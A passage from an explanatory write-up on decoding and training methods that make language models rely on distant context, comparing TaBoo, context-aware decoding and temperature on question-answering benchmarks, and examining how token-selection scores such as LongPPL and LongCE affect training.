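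3. Multiply the probabilities of those tokens by a fixed factor, *λ*, rescale the distribution and sample from it.

In Mara's story, only "barn" qualifies. With a factor of 2, for example, its probability rises from 0.7 to 0.82.

The cut-off in the first step is so low that most predictions probably exceed it, judging by the DaMCL results. Most of the targeting must therefore come from the second step.

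The researchers tested that step on questions about stories from NarrativeQA whose answers were one or two words long. With a minimum rise in probability of 0.05 to 0.07, it picked over half of the correct answer tokens and fewer than 5 per cent of the others. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the threshold itself limits how many wrong tokens any method can pick. Probabilities sum to one, so at most 20 tokens can each gain 0.05, which is 0.02 per cent of a vocabulary of 100,000.

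The main experiment compared ordinary nucleus sampling, context-aware decoding with *α* = 0.5, and TaBoo on three question-answering collections. Each model answered every question five times. The table shows the average F1, which here measures how far the words of an answer match those of the reference answer:

| Collection | Model | Ordinary sampling | Context-aware decoding | TaBoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
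| NarrativeQA | LLaMA-2-7B | 16.1 | 22.5 | 24.1 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B | 24.0 | 35.4 | 32.0 |
| | Mistral-7B | 25.7 | 34.3 | 35.3 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 33.6 | 36.6 | 38.5 |
| HotpotQA | LLaMA-2-7B | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| | LLaMA-3-8B | 29.2 | 27.7 | 33.1 |
| | Mistral-7B | 33.0 | 35.9 | 37.1 |
| | Qwen2-7B | 59.4 | 59.3 | 63.2 |
| MultiFieldQA | LLaMA-3-8B | 19.9 | 18.8 | 21.9 |
| | Mistral-7B | 20.6 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
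| | Qwen2-7B | 31.1 | 30.6 | 32.3 |

TaBoo beats ordinary sampling in all 11 comparisons and context-aware decoding in 10. (The paper's text reports 11 of 12, but there are only 11 comparisons because LLaMA-2-7B could not process the long documents in MultiFieldQA.) Context-aware decoding beats TaBoo only on NarrativeQA with LLaMA-3-8B, by 3.4 points. It does worse than ordinary sampling in five comparisons, which supports the case for adjusting fewer words.

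### Better use of the text, or just less randomness?

Boosting might improve average scores simply by making a model choose its most probable word more often. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random sampling is, also does this, and it doesn't require a short window. For example, a temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

The next table compares the methods in three versions of Mara's story, using *α* = 0.5 for context-aware decoding and a factor of 2 for TaBoo. In the version with a strong habit, the model gives "car", "barn" and "house" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 with the full story. With the short window, it gives them 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15. In the version with an outdated fact, Mara has moved the key to the house, so "barn" is wrong.

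| Probability of "barn" | Original story | Strong habit | Outdated fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short window | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Full story | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Context-aware decoding | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| TaBoo | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Temperature of 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

In the original story, a lower temperature works as well as either boosting method. In the strong-habit case, only boosting moves "barn" ahead of "car", which is the kind of correction it is meant to make. In the outdated-fact case, all three methods make the wrong answer more probable. Boosting increases the influence of the distant text whether or not the model uses it correctly.

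The best-of-five scores, which count only the best of each model's five answers, give some support to the simpler explanation. Ordinary sampling beats TaBoo on this score in 4 of the 11 comparisons, including 3 of the 4 on HotpotQA. With Qwen2-7B on HotpotQA, for instance, TaBoo raises the average F1 from 59.4 to 63.2 but lowers the best-of-five score from 80.5 to 79.2, as one would expect if the five answers had become more alike. Comparing TaBoo with ordinary sampling at several lower temperatures would show how much of the gain depends on the short window.

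### What the gains say about the flags

A method can work even if many of its flags are wrong. Suppose two models have average losses of 0.8 and 1.2 on tokens that really depend on distant text, and a third of the flagged tokens are false alarms on which both models have a loss of 0.5. Their LongPPL scores are then 2.01 and 2.63. The false alarms reduce the difference between the models, but the better model still ranks first.

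Imprecise scores also worked well in training. With *K* and *d* both at 4,000, the short window ranges from about 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, so a token's weight depends partly on where it falls in its block. LongCE still scored higher on LongEval with this setting than with the more precise default. Helm and colleagues also found that scores from a 1-billion-parameter model were about as useful for training Llama-3 8B as scores from the original 8-billion-parameter model.

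They provide more direct evidence by changing which tokens they selected. In these experiments, the original model supplied the short-context prediction and the selection covered 40 per cent of tokens:

| Tokens selected for training | MMLU | LongBench | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, equal weights | 63.4 | 44.4 | 89.9 |
| Largest changes in either direction | 63.7 | 45.1 | 90.4 |
| Largest gains in probability | 59.3 | 43.8 | 85.3 |
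| Largest losses in probability | 64.1 | 40.3 | 77.7 |
| Probability at least doubled, plus random tokens | 62.7 | 45.8 | 90.3 |
| Probability at least halved, plus random tokens | 63.5 | 44.4 | 89.5 |

Training on the tokens with the largest losses left the RULER score at its level before any long-text training, while training on those with the largest gains raised it by more than 7 points. The scores therefore contain information about which groups of tokens help a model learn to use long texts. But training on the largest gains alone was worse than training on all tokens. Helm and colleagues suggest that this selection included many tokens whose probability had barely risen.

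The selection that required the probability to double did much better. However, only about 5 to 15 per cent of tokens passed that test, and the researchers chose the rest of the 40 per cent at random, so the result cannot show that each selected token was the right one to select.

One could test whether the gains depend on which tokens get the high weights by shuffling the weights among the tokens of each document before training. If the gains remained, they would have to come from something else, such as the uneven weighting itself.
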